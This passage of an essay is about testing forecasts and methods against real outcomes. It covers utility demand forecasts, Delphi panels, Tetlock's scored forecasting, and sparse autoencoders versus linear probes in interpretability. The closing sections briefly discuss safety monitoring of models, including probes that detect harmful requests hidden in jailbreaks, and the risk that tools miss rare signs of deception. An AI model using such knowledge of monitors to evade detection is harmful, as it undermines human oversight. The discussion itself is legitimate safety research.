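A factory that checks a part every hour can easily wait for eight observations. A utility that gets one forecast error a year would have to wait eight years, and by then it may have built the power plant. A threshold of 2 would suit the utility better. It would cause a false alarm about once in 39 years, and a false alarm would do little harm if it led only to a review of the forecasting method.

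The formula assumes that errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have a known standard deviation. Errors in one-year forecasts may come close to meeting these assumptions. Errors in ten-year forecasts issued in successive years are far from independent, because each forecast shares nine of its ten years with the next, and a single recession can make all of them too high.

### A benchmark with the same blind spot

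Charles Nelson, the economist who had tested the Federal Reserve's model in 1972, later examined NERC's record with Stephen Peck. They found that the forecasts were not excessively optimistic compared with a standard time-series method, which extrapolates demand from its past values, but that the early forecasts were too optimistic compared with a simple equation that used price and income. In *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (1989), Nelson, Peck and Uhler returned to the question of whether forecasters should have foreseen the slowdown.

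The two benchmarks led to different conclusions because the time-series method made the same mistake as the utilities. Both relied on past growth in demand and ignored price. When prices changed direction, their errors were similar, so the error ratio stayed close to 1. The comparison made the utilities look unlucky because a benchmark can't expose a faulty assumption that it shares.

Price mattered a great deal to electricity demand in the 1970s. After falling for twenty years, the price of electricity, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 4 percent a year from 1970 to 1982. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in demand that follows a 1 percent rise in price. *The Econometric Approach to Electricity Supply and Demand* (Asbury 1974), a review for Argonne National Laboratory, reported that three research teams had found long-run elasticities of about −1.25 and a fourth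 had found −0.86. At those values, a price rise of 4 percent a year would eventually cut annual demand growth by between 3 and 5 percentage points. The actual slowdown was 4.5 points, but the match is only rough, since the economy also slowed and customers take years to replace their heaters and appliances.

In 1972, before NERC published its first ten-year forecast, Chapman, Tyrrell and Mount warned in *Science* that projections of electricity demand were probably too high in the long run. Chern (1976), in *Energy Demand and Interfuel Substitution in the Combined Residential and Commercial Sector*, credited them with illustrating that higher real prices could substantially reduce the growth in demand.

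The utilities had a partial defence, since a planner in 1974 could fairly have said that the new equations were not ready. Asbury accepted that customers respond to price, but judged none of the models in the review adequate for predicting future consumption. Some left out the supply side of the market, and others could not handle a change in long-run trends. But using a trend line meant assuming that whatever falling prices had done for demand in the 1960s would continue, and Asbury expected the real cost of supply to rise.

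National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a technical study of the 1974 to 1983 editions, attributed the forecast errors to the unexpected economic slowdown and one of two mistakes about price. Either forecasters did not expect high prices to last, or they underestimated how strongly customers would respond. A forecaster with a good method could still misjudge future prices, but misjudging customers' response is a fault in the method. An analyst with an econometric model can tell which mistake occurred by rerunning the model with the actual prices. A trend line has no price input, so its users cannot find out which mistake they made.

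Electricity demand is still hard to forecast with a model that includes price, because somebody has to predict the price. In the early 1980s, the Department of Energy's statistical agency expected real electricity prices to rise by less than 0.5 percent a year until 1985, while the forecasting firm Data Resources expected 3.7 percent. With an elasticity of −1.25, that difference changes long-run demand growth by about 4 percentage points a year, almost as much as the slowdown that the utilities had failed to predict.

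### What the forecasts cost

Utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, and had almost $10 billion tied up at 26 of the abandoned sites. They also finished plants that they did not yet need. Their reserve margin, the amount by which planned supply exceeds peak demand, rose from about 21 percent in 1973 to a high of about 37 percent. Demand was only one reason for the cancellations. The real cost of building a nuclear plant had also risen more than fivefold, and the utilities' finances had deteriorated.

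The most notorious case was the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities that set out to build five nuclear plants in the Pacific Northwest. According to a history of the project published by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body, forecasters commonly assumed that the growth of the last two or three years would continue. They also believed that electricity was so cheap that customers wouldn't use less if the price rose.

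Much of the regional forecast, which looked like the combined judgement of many utilities, came from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sold electricity from the Columbia River dams. Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities that had no forecasters of their own. The utilities sent these to a regional committee, which added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville.

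In January 1976, Seattle published *Energy 1990*, an independent study of its future electricity demand. *Energy 1990* predicted that people would use less electricity as the price rose and found that conservation could reduce the need for new plants. In July, the city council voted to stay out of the fourth and fifth plants. The same month, 88 other utilities signed contracts to pay for them, whether or not the plants were ever finished. Just before the signing deadline, Bonneville received a consultant's report that conservation could cost as little as one-sixth as much as nuclear power, but it did not release the report until October.

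A sign test would not have helped the utilities in July 1976. NERC had cut its national forecast at most twice by then, and two cuts in a row happen by chance a quarter of the time. Seattle got the right answer earlier by questioning the assumption about price. A sign test could still have limited the damage later, because NERC made its fifth straight cut in 1979 and the Supply System kept selling bonds for the two plants until March 1981.

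*Region at the Crossroads* (1978), a report to Congress by its auditor, the GAO, compared the utilities' forecast of 4.8 percent annual growth in electricity demand with a rival forecast of 2.7 percent. Over twenty years, demand would multiply by about 2.6 at the first rate and by 1.7 at the second. GAO found that at the lower rate, with moderate incentives for conservation, the plants already approved would meet demand until 1995. It advised the region not to rush into building more.

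The estimated cost of the five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. To pay for the first three, Bonneville raised its rates four times between 1979 and 1983, to more than six times their earlier level. The plants were meant to meet growing demand, but they made electricity more expensive, which gave customers a reason to use less. Electricity use in the region was falling by 1981. The Supply System abandoned the fourth and fifth plants in 1982 and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, the largest municipal default in American history at the time. It finished only one of the five plants.

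Better forecasts would not have prevented all of this. The builders designed the plants as they built them and often had to redo finished work, interest rates reached record levels, and the state supreme court released the utilities from their contracts. But the utilities would have had much less reason to sign those contracts if forecasters had not predicted a shortage.

In response, the region's planners replaced the single forecast with four. The Northwest Power Planning Council's *1983 Northwest Conservation and Electric Power Plan* set out forecasts from low growth to high, each with its own schedule of power sources.

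### The opposite error

The utilities kept cutting their forecasts until 1987, even though the forecasts had stopped being too high years earlier. *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2004) compared the forecasts from 1983 onwards with actual growth in peak demand and found that NERC had always predicted too little. Someone who used the sign test in 1983 could therefore have correctly predicted more cuts but wrongly concluded that demand would fall short of the forecast. The test can show that forecasters are using information badly, but not whether their latest figure is too high or too low.

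Forecasters may even have repeated their old mistake in the opposite direction. When demand surged in the mid-1980s, utilities blamed the weather. *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand*, an article from the time, suggested that they were overlooking the effect of falling real prices. Utilities also had a motive to forecast low. After the losses of the 1970s, they wanted to avoid committing to large plants, and Hudson noted that a modest underestimate would reduce the pressure to build.

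By the early 1990s, NERC gave a range with its forecasts, so readers could check whether its errors were larger than it expected. It put an 80 percent chance on peak demand growing by between 0.7 and 2.9 percent a year from 1991 to 2001. Hudson doubted that anyone could be so sure, given how much the forecasts had changed in the previous decade. *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2000) gives NERC's figures for growth in demand over the previous ten years, which were 3 percent a year in the eastern grid, 2.4 percent in the western and 3.2 percent in Texas. These rates are close to the top of the range or above it. One such result doesn't discredit the range, since outcomes should fall outside an 80 percent range one time in five. The consistent underestimates are stronger evidence against the method, and NERC said it would change its methods.

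In 2025 and 2026, data centres have pushed demand forecasts up again. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) describes a series of reports from consulting and investment firms that together suggest a power crisis could be coming. Planners now have to worry both about building too little, which risks shortages, and about building too much, which may leave other customers paying for idle plants.

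If the forecasts are still too low, actual demand should keep exceeding the one-year-ahead forecasts, and planners should have to keep raising their long-range forecasts. Five upward revisions in a row would be as suspicious as five downward ones. The same applies to revisions to forecasts of AI progress, which a later section examines. If the forecasts are too high, the first sign should be data centres that never open or that use less power than their owners requested. A utility could record how much data-centre demand it expects to connect each year, compare that with how much it actually connects, and run a cumulative-sum test on the difference to detect forecasts that are persistently too high or too low.

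An estimate based on the number of AI chips that manufacturers can deliver, and the power each chip uses, would be a better check on a utility's forecast than another utility's forecast, because it doesn't depend on developers' requests. A developer can ask several utilities to supply the same planned data centre. If each utility includes the request in its forecast, the forecasts would agree but all be too high, and the regional total would count one building several times.

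## Checking that agreement is not mistaken for accuracy: Delphi and futures research

Experts who share an outdated assumption, or who have heard one another's answers, can agree closely and all be wrong. Their agreement is good evidence only if they reached it independently or have a record of being right. A community can check its accuracy by comparing its forecasts with what happened. In the 1960s and 1970s, many futures researchers relied on the Delphi method, which brings experts' estimates closer together. They often measured how much the estimates converged but seldom measured their accuracy.

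### How Delphi works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi in the early 1950s at RAND, a research corporation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. They wanted to avoid the faults of committees, in which the person who talks most can sway everyone else. In a Delphi study, experts never meet. They answer a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then answer again.

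In the best-known early study, six panels answered questions about science, population, automation, space, war and weapons in four rounds, about two months apart (Gordon and Helmer, 1964, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*). In the first round, the science panel listed inventions and discoveries that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, and the organisers sorted these into 49 items. In the second, each expert estimated how likely each item was in various periods. From these estimates the organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance, then found the median year and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In the third round, they reported where most of the panel stood on selected items and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth, the panel saw those reasons and answered again.

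In one question, Gordon and Helmer asked the panel when the use of drugs to change people's personalities would become widespread and socially accepted. The median answer moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 within about four months. They reworded the question along the way and some panellists were replaced, so persuasion may explain only part of the shift. Across all the repeated questions, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width.

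In an invented example, five experts estimate when a technology will arrive, and the true answer is 2010. After each round, everyone moves halfway towards the median, so the estimates converge without anyone learning anything.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1973 | 1979 | 1982 |
| Expert B | 1981 | 1983 | 1984 |
| Expert C | 1985 | 1985 | 1985 |
| Expert D | 1993 | 1989 | 1987 |
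| Expert E | 2013 | 1999 | 1992 |
| Median | 1985 | 1985 | 1985 |
| Range | 40 years | 20 years | 10 years |

The group looks four times as sure by the third round, but its forecast is still 25 years too early. Expert E's first answer was nearly right, but E lost most of that accuracy by moving toward the others' answers. The true date was within the range of answers in the first round but outside it in later rounds.

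The median is still a sensible choice for a planner who needs one number. It is always at least as close to the truth as half of the group's answers, so it is safer than a randomly chosen expert's answer. But the planner could have had the same median after the first round, with a more accurate picture of how much the experts disagreed.

### How the 1964 forecasts fared

Gordon and Helmer used the panels' median dates to describe the world in 1984 and 2000. In the table, a forecast counts as right only if the development had arrived by the date given.

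| Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | Arrived in 1969 |
| Organ transplants and artificial organs common | 1984 | Right for kidneys and pacemakers |
| Permanent base on the moon | 1984 | Wrong |
| World population of 4.3 billion | 1984 | About 4.8 billion |
| Correction of hereditary defects possible | 2000 | Roughly right: doctors reported an early success with gene therapy in 2000 |
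| Fusion as a source of energy | 2000 | Wrong |
| People have landed on Mars | 2000 | Wrong |
| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 6.1 billion |

A median date is the year by which the panel thought a development had an even chance of happening, so even a perfect panel should see about half of its dates pass without the event. The misses in the table therefore don't show on their own that the panel forecast badly. The errors on space are more worrying because they came from a single shared assumption. The space panel agreed most closely about events in the next 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this agreement to the firm timetable that its members expected to keep. Governments then cut spending on space, and the whole timetable slipped.

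A simple extrapolation would have predicted the world's population in 2000 more accurately than the panel did. The study put the 1963 population at about 3.1 billion. Growth of 2 percent a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have produced 6.4 billion by 2000, which is 0.3 billion too high, while the panel's forecast was 1 billion too low. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel expected much slower growth than an extrapolation would give, and wondered whether another round or two would have made the panel less optimistic.

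The automation panel converged in the wrong direction on the question of when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the third round, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. After the organisers clarified the wording, it ran from 1984 to 2000, with a median of 1990. No machine could do this by 2000. Gordon and Helmer presented the narrower range as an example of the better consensus they had hoped for, and in 1964 they could not have known that the wider range was the better forecast.

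Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the forecasts were reliable, and they listed faults in their own study, including vague questions and too little attention to minority opinions. Of the 82 participants, 42 were RAND staff or consultants, so many of them may have shared assumptions before the first questionnaire went out. Gordon and Helmer defended the method by arguing that governments would rely on experts' intuition about the distant future anyway, and that most objections to Delphi applied even more strongly to casual guesses.

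### Testing Delphi on questions with known answers

In the 1960s, nobody could yet score forecasts for the year 2000, so *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) tested Delphi on factual questions. Dalkey asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students could only make informed guesses, but Dalkey could look up the answers. Guesses at the same number often differed by a factor of 10,000.

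After the students saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, a split as uneven as 89 to 51 would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Delphi therefore helped, but more than a third of the changes in the median were away from the truth.

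Dalkey also worked out why feedback helped. The students who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the true answer is 100, two well-informed people guess 90 and 110, and two others guess 180 and 220, for an average of 150. If the less informed pair move halfway to that average, to 165 and 185, the group's average falls to 137.5. But feedback makes a group less accurate when its less accurate members are the ones who keep their answers. If the well-informed pair move halfway instead, to 120 and 130, and the others stay at 180 and 220, the average rises to 162.5.

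Feedback therefore improves a forecast when people who know less are also more willing to change their minds. This is plausible for a question about telephones, because most people can tell they are guessing. It is less plausible for the date of a moon base, because the most confident people may be the ones planning to build it.

Dalkey compared the spread of the students' answers with their errors. In the first round, when the students answered separately, groups that agreed more closely also tended to be more accurate. After feedback, the same level of agreement went with a larger error than before. People moved towards the group's median much more strongly than towards the truth, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". Agreement among experts who answer independently is therefore some evidence of accuracy, but much of the agreement added by Delphi's feedback is not.

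### Sackman's attack and the replies

RAND, which invented the Delphi method, later published a severe critique of it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by professional standards for psychological tests. Those standards require test designers to show that a questionnaire's results are stable and predict something outside the questionnaire. Delphi's users had rarely tried to show either. Even a plan to score old forecasts relied on asking people whether the events had happened, so it would have checked opinions against other opinions.

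Sackman argued that Delphi's consensus came largely from suggestion. An experiment by the psychologist Douglas McGregor, published in 1938, shows how strong this effect can be. McGregor asked 246 people to predict the membership of the American Communist Party, which was then about 35,000. With no information, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. When he gave them figures five times too large, the middle half ran from 160,000 to 180,000, so they agreed closely on a number that was badly wrong. McGregor gave people a false fact, whereas Delphi gives them their own group's median, so his experiment points to a risk in Delphi more than it tests the method.

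Sackman also cited a Delphi forecast of the 1952 presidential election. After four rounds, the seven panellists converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost heavily to Dwight Eisenhower. One election is weak evidence, but this was one of the few Delphi forecasts that could be judged right or wrong without dispute.

Sackman's case against the experts themselves is weaker. He cited a study in which 25 housewives and 26 experts gave similar forecasts about communications services in the home. Nobody had scored either group's forecasts, so the similarity does not show that the experts were wrong. Sackman was himself relying on agreement when he needed a measure of accuracy. In an earlier study that did score short-term predictions, better-informed people were right 56 percent of the time and less-informed people 50 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

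Sackman recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be sound. But he did not compare it systematically with the alternatives, and he admitted that he had not proved most Delphi results unreliable. In 1975, Peter Goldschmidt replied that Sackman had confused badly run studies with the method itself. Joseph Coates replied the same year that Delphi was a way to gather considered judgement on questions that no scientific model could answer, so scientific test standards were the wrong way to judge it. Coates's argument is reasonable when a panel is choosing priorities or looking for ideas, but it is a poor defence of a panel's median forecast date, which is either right or wrong.

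*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the international institute near Vienna where the world modellers also met, conceded that forecasts were often inaccurate. It argued that a forecast is useful if it helps a planner separate uncertainty that nobody can remove from uncertainty that more work would reduce. This is worthwhile, but a planner still has to score some forecasts to learn which uncertainties the work reduced.

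Later experiments were kinder to Delphi than Sackman had been. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the published comparisons:

| Rival to Delphi | Delphi did better | Rival did better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined answers of people who did not interact | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi were no better than combining separate answers, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons less than 1 percent of the time. The result against discussion groups is much less certain, because five or more wins out of six would happen by chance about 11 percent of the time. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured group methods. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, pointed out that there were still few validation studies and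 that these often failed to describe the relevant conditions. The experiments support Delphi as a way to combine people's judgement, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can usefully judge what the world will be like in 40 years.

### A hundred "very likely" innovations

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener gave later researchers an unusually good chance to score a long-range forecast. Kahn had worked at RAND before founding the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that studied the future. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century, including pocket telephones, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

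Richard Albright scored the list in a 2002 article in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. A panel of reviewers judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived by 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright attributed the difference to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing, which gave forecasters a trend they could rely on.

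The panel's verdicts depend partly on opinion, because reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a technology that exists only in a few laboratories has "arrived". But events called "very likely" should happen far more than half the time, so the panel would have had to accept many more items for the forecast to be accurate. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident about technology in general, although they were impressively right about computers.

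William Ascher had already offered an explanation for such errors in *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners* (1978). He compared old forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with what had happened. He found that forecasters' core assumptions affected accuracy more than their choice of technique. More recent forecasts were usually better, mainly because their assumptions were more up to date. Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for forecasters' habit of keeping an assumption after evidence contradicted it. For example, American demographers kept projecting low birth rates after the baby boom had begun.

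Assumption drag is easy to miss in a community that checks its work by looking for agreement. If everyone on a panel learned the same birth rate from the same textbook, their estimates in a Delphi study will fall in a reassuringly narrow range around that rate. Complicated models can have the same problem, because their equations do not update assumptions that come from outside the model.

However, technique and assumptions are not completely separate. The electricity planners' trend lines, for example, contained a hidden assumption about prices. Ascher's finding is a reason to check assumptions first, but assumptions are easier to check in some techniques than in others.

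### From prediction to scenarios

Futures research was popular in the 1970s. American universities created dozens of courses on it, and by 1975 a research service of Congress had a five-analyst group working on long-term questions. Rejeski and Olson's *Has Futurism Failed?* puts the field's peak in the United States at 1980. That congressional group closed in the early 1980s, and Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. One editor estimated that writers later published about half as much about the future as they had in the mid-1970s.

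Failed forecasts were part of the reason futures research lost standing in the United States. Critics could point to the promised life of leisure from automation and to predictions that contradicted one another. But Rejeski and Olson also describe causes that had little to do with accuracy. The Reagan administration saw less need for government planning, business leaders disliked gloomy work such as the report to the Club of Rome, and many of the field's eminent founders died. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment partly because members suspected it of political bias. The field's loss of standing is therefore poor evidence about its methods. Outside the United States, dozens of countries began official studies of their own futures.

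Many of the remaining futurists stopped trying to predict the future and instead wrote scenarios, which are plausible stories about different ways it might go. Kahn had developed scenarios at RAND for military planners, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted them in the late 1960s. Its managers planned for a disruption to Middle Eastern supplies without needing to know whether one was coming, and the company diversified its sources before the oil embargo of 1973–74.

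The change was partly a sensible response to the 1964 panels, which had shown how far the future could depart from a median date. A company that prepares for several possibilities will suffer less when one forecast fails. But the change also made the work harder to test. If a set of scenarios includes both high and low oil prices, almost any price will seem to confirm it. Shell's success is one well-known case, and we can't infer from it how often scenarios led companies to prepare for things that never happened.

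The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argued that whether people can act on a forecast is a better measure of it than accuracy. It defined a successful forecast as one that leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. This is a demanding test if someone compares results, for example between similar departments that do and do not use scenarios, but managers' reports that the exercise was helpful are not enough to show that decisions improved. Scenario writers can also give each scenario a probability and a date so that others can score it later.

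### Tetlock's experts and their excuses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock checked political forecasts against what happened, which futurists had rarely done with their own. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on more than 27,000 forecasts made over nearly two decades by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. For a typical question, the experts gave a probability to each of three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

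One common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. For a question about whether something will happen, it is the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 90 percent chance each, and seven happen. The score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10, or 0.25. Someone who said 50 percent every time would also have scored 0.25, so the confident forecaster gained nothing from being right seven times out of ten. An answer of 70 percent each time would have scored 0.21. The score rewards knowledge, but takes the reward away if the forecaster exaggerates it.

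On average, Tetlock's experts did little better than someone who gave all three possible outcomes equal chances. Simple rules that extended recent trends beat the experts, and formal statistical models did better still. The experts were about as accurate outside their own specialities as within them. They beat a group of undergraduates, so knowledge helped, but knowledge beyond that of a well-informed reader added little accuracy. The most accurate experts tended to draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions, while those who explained everything with one big theory did worse.

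These results apply to hard questions, often about events several years away. They do not show that experts are useless at explaining a country's politics or at forecasting next week's events.

Tetlock also recorded what experts said when they were wrong. He identified seven defences, most of which appear in the cases above. The right-hand column lists what a forecaster could write down beforehand so that others can check each defence.

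| Defence | What to record in advance |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast were never met | The conditions |
| An outside shock upset everything | Which shocks would cancel the forecast |
| It almost happened | What would count as a near miss, in either direction |
| It has not happened yet | A final date |
| Politics is too unpredictable to forecast | A probability that reflects this |
| It was better to err on this side | The size of any safety margin |
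| An unlikely thing happened | Probabilities for many events, scored together |

Any of these defences can be true. The oil shock of 1973 did upset economic forecasts, and unlikely things happen. But experts whose forecasts had failed used these defences much more than those whose forecasts had come true. A forecaster who blames a narrow miss on bad luck should also admit when a narrow success was good luck, but few did. Tetlock had asked some experts beforehand how much a given outcome would change their minds. When that outcome went against them, they usually changed their minds less than they had predicted.

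Tetlock also had some of his experts work through scenarios, imagining several possible futures in detail. Each future began to seem more likely to them, and the probabilities they gave added up to more than 100 percent. The open-minded experts, who had been the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. Scenarios can therefore make probability estimates worse, though they may still help people prepare.

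### Scored forecasting today

From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The organisers scored every forecast against what happened, and a small group, whom Tetlock and Mellers called superforecasters, stayed unusually accurate from year to year. Some of them worked in teams and shared their reasoning, much as a Delphi panel does. Unlike Delphi organisers, the researchers knew from past scores whose judgement deserved more weight and could test whether teamwork improved accuracy.

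The Forecasting Research Institute now runs ForecastBench, which scores people and AI models on questions whose answers nobody knows when they make their forecasts. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model it had tested, using a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. The superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, before many of the models existed, so the comparison depends on how accurate the difficulty estimates are. Anyone can rerun it with the newer models that have come out since, because the scores depend on recorded events and not on whether the forecasters agree.

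## Checking interpretability: does looking inside a model beat simpler tools?

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour from the computations inside it. They cannot check their explanations against known answers, as forecasters eventually can, because nobody knows for certain which concepts a model uses. From 2023, many researchers relied on a tool called the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and judged it mainly by measures that did not require known answers. In early 2025, several teams compared SAEs with simpler tools on practical tasks and found that SAEs usually did worse.

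### Why researchers looked past the neurons

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron takes the stream as input, produces a single number called its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that number. If every neuron stood for one concept, a researcher could tell what the model was computing by checking which neurons were active.

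Early evidence suggested that a single neuron could respond to several unrelated things. In one image model, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, described a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

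The usual explanation was superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept its own direction, meaning a particular pattern of values across the neurons. A network with two neurons and three concepts could use (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.866) for cars and (−0.5, −0.866) for taxes. A text strongly about cars might then produce (−1, 1.73). The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so anyone who studies that neuron alone will find a mixture of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed that very small networks do store concepts this way, but warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

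### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes in the model's activations x, passes them through a wide hidden layer z, and uses z to rebuild the original numbers:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

In the basic design, f replaces negative values with zero. Each unit in the hidden layer has its own direction, stored in W_dec, and training adjusts the directions and the other weights to make this loss as small as possible on average:

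‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between x and x̂. The second is λ times the sum of the hidden units' activations, which penalises the SAE for using many units at once.

In the example, an SAE with a unit for cars can rebuild (−1, 1.73) with that unit alone, at an activation of 2. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2. An SAE whose units point along the two axes needs activations of 1 and 1.73, for a loss of 0.27. The penalty therefore favours the car unit. But the formula contains nothing about concepts, so researchers had to assume that the reconstruction with the lowest loss would use the same concepts as the model.

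Real SAEs are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) expanded a list of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 hidden units, with 80 to 320 active for each token.

In its summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic hoped that developers could eventually monitor and steer models from the inside, and suggested that the main obstacle was now engineering rather than science. Within a year or so, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on large commercial models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The most ambitious plan, which some called enumerative safety, was to list everything a model represents and check the list for anything dangerous.

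### Good scores from untrained networks

Researchers judged SAEs partly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations. They also used auto-interpretability, in which a second AI model reads the texts that activate a hidden unit and writes a description, such as "legal language". The score measures how well the description predicts where the unit is active in other texts.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these measures on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the randomized networks. For the larger models, the SAEs' hidden units often scored about as well as those from trained networks. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a control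 where the same word produced different random numbers each time it appeared.

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on a one-layer model in 2023, and their SAE passed. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored lower than trained ones among the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The original check was sound, but its result did not hold for the larger models that mattered for safety.

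SAEs may still find something in trained networks despite these scores. Language has a sparse structure because most words and topics are rare, and even a random network may pass that structure along. Heap and colleagues also found a measure that, unlike the standard scores, did separate the two kinds of network. In trained networks, hidden units in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represent abstract concepts, while most units in random networks still responded to only one or a few.

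Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known concepts. They represented the concepts as 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 at a time to produce each activation. In the more realistic version, some concepts appeared much more often than others. Four SAE designs each captured about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the concepts, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but missing the rare concepts would be a serious fault in a safety tool, since signs of deception may be rare too.

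The same team trained SAEs on real models while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near random starting values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well at making targeted edits to the model. The most flexible version still left considerable room for learning, which makes the comparison weaker evidence against normal SAEs. Each direction could turn until its cosine similarity with its starting direction fell to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. At that limit, 36 percent of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) is new.

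### The contest with linear probes

A linear probe is a much simpler way to read a concept from a model's activations. A researcher collects labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a set of weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. The probe involves no theory about which concepts the model uses, so it can serve as a benchmark in the same way as an autoregression did for economic models. Researchers often score it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

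An SAE probe fits the same kind of formula to a small number of SAE units instead of the raw activations. If those units stand for real concepts, the probe should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, especially when examples are scarce or unusual.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 113 datasets. They simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on practice data and then applies it to new data. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option made overall results slightly worse. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. One hidden unit detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only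 0.64 when the text was in French.

Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single biology task in October 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such an advantage could depend on how strong the competing method was. SAE probes that read only the last token of each text won on 2.2 percent of datasets. That rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use the whole text, but fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could use it too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team admitted that promising results had "initially tricked" them and that they had wanted SAEs to win. Unlike the econometricians Armstrong criticised, they also worked to improve the competing method.

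Repairs to the method had not made much difference. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones were slightly better for probing, but the trend could have been due to chance.

### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious safety goals, they "should enable us to do something new today", so the researchers tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests to a chat model.

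The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. Some of the new examples hid a harmful request inside an unfamiliar jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capitals. The researchers expected SAE probes to have an advantage on these unfamiliar examples.

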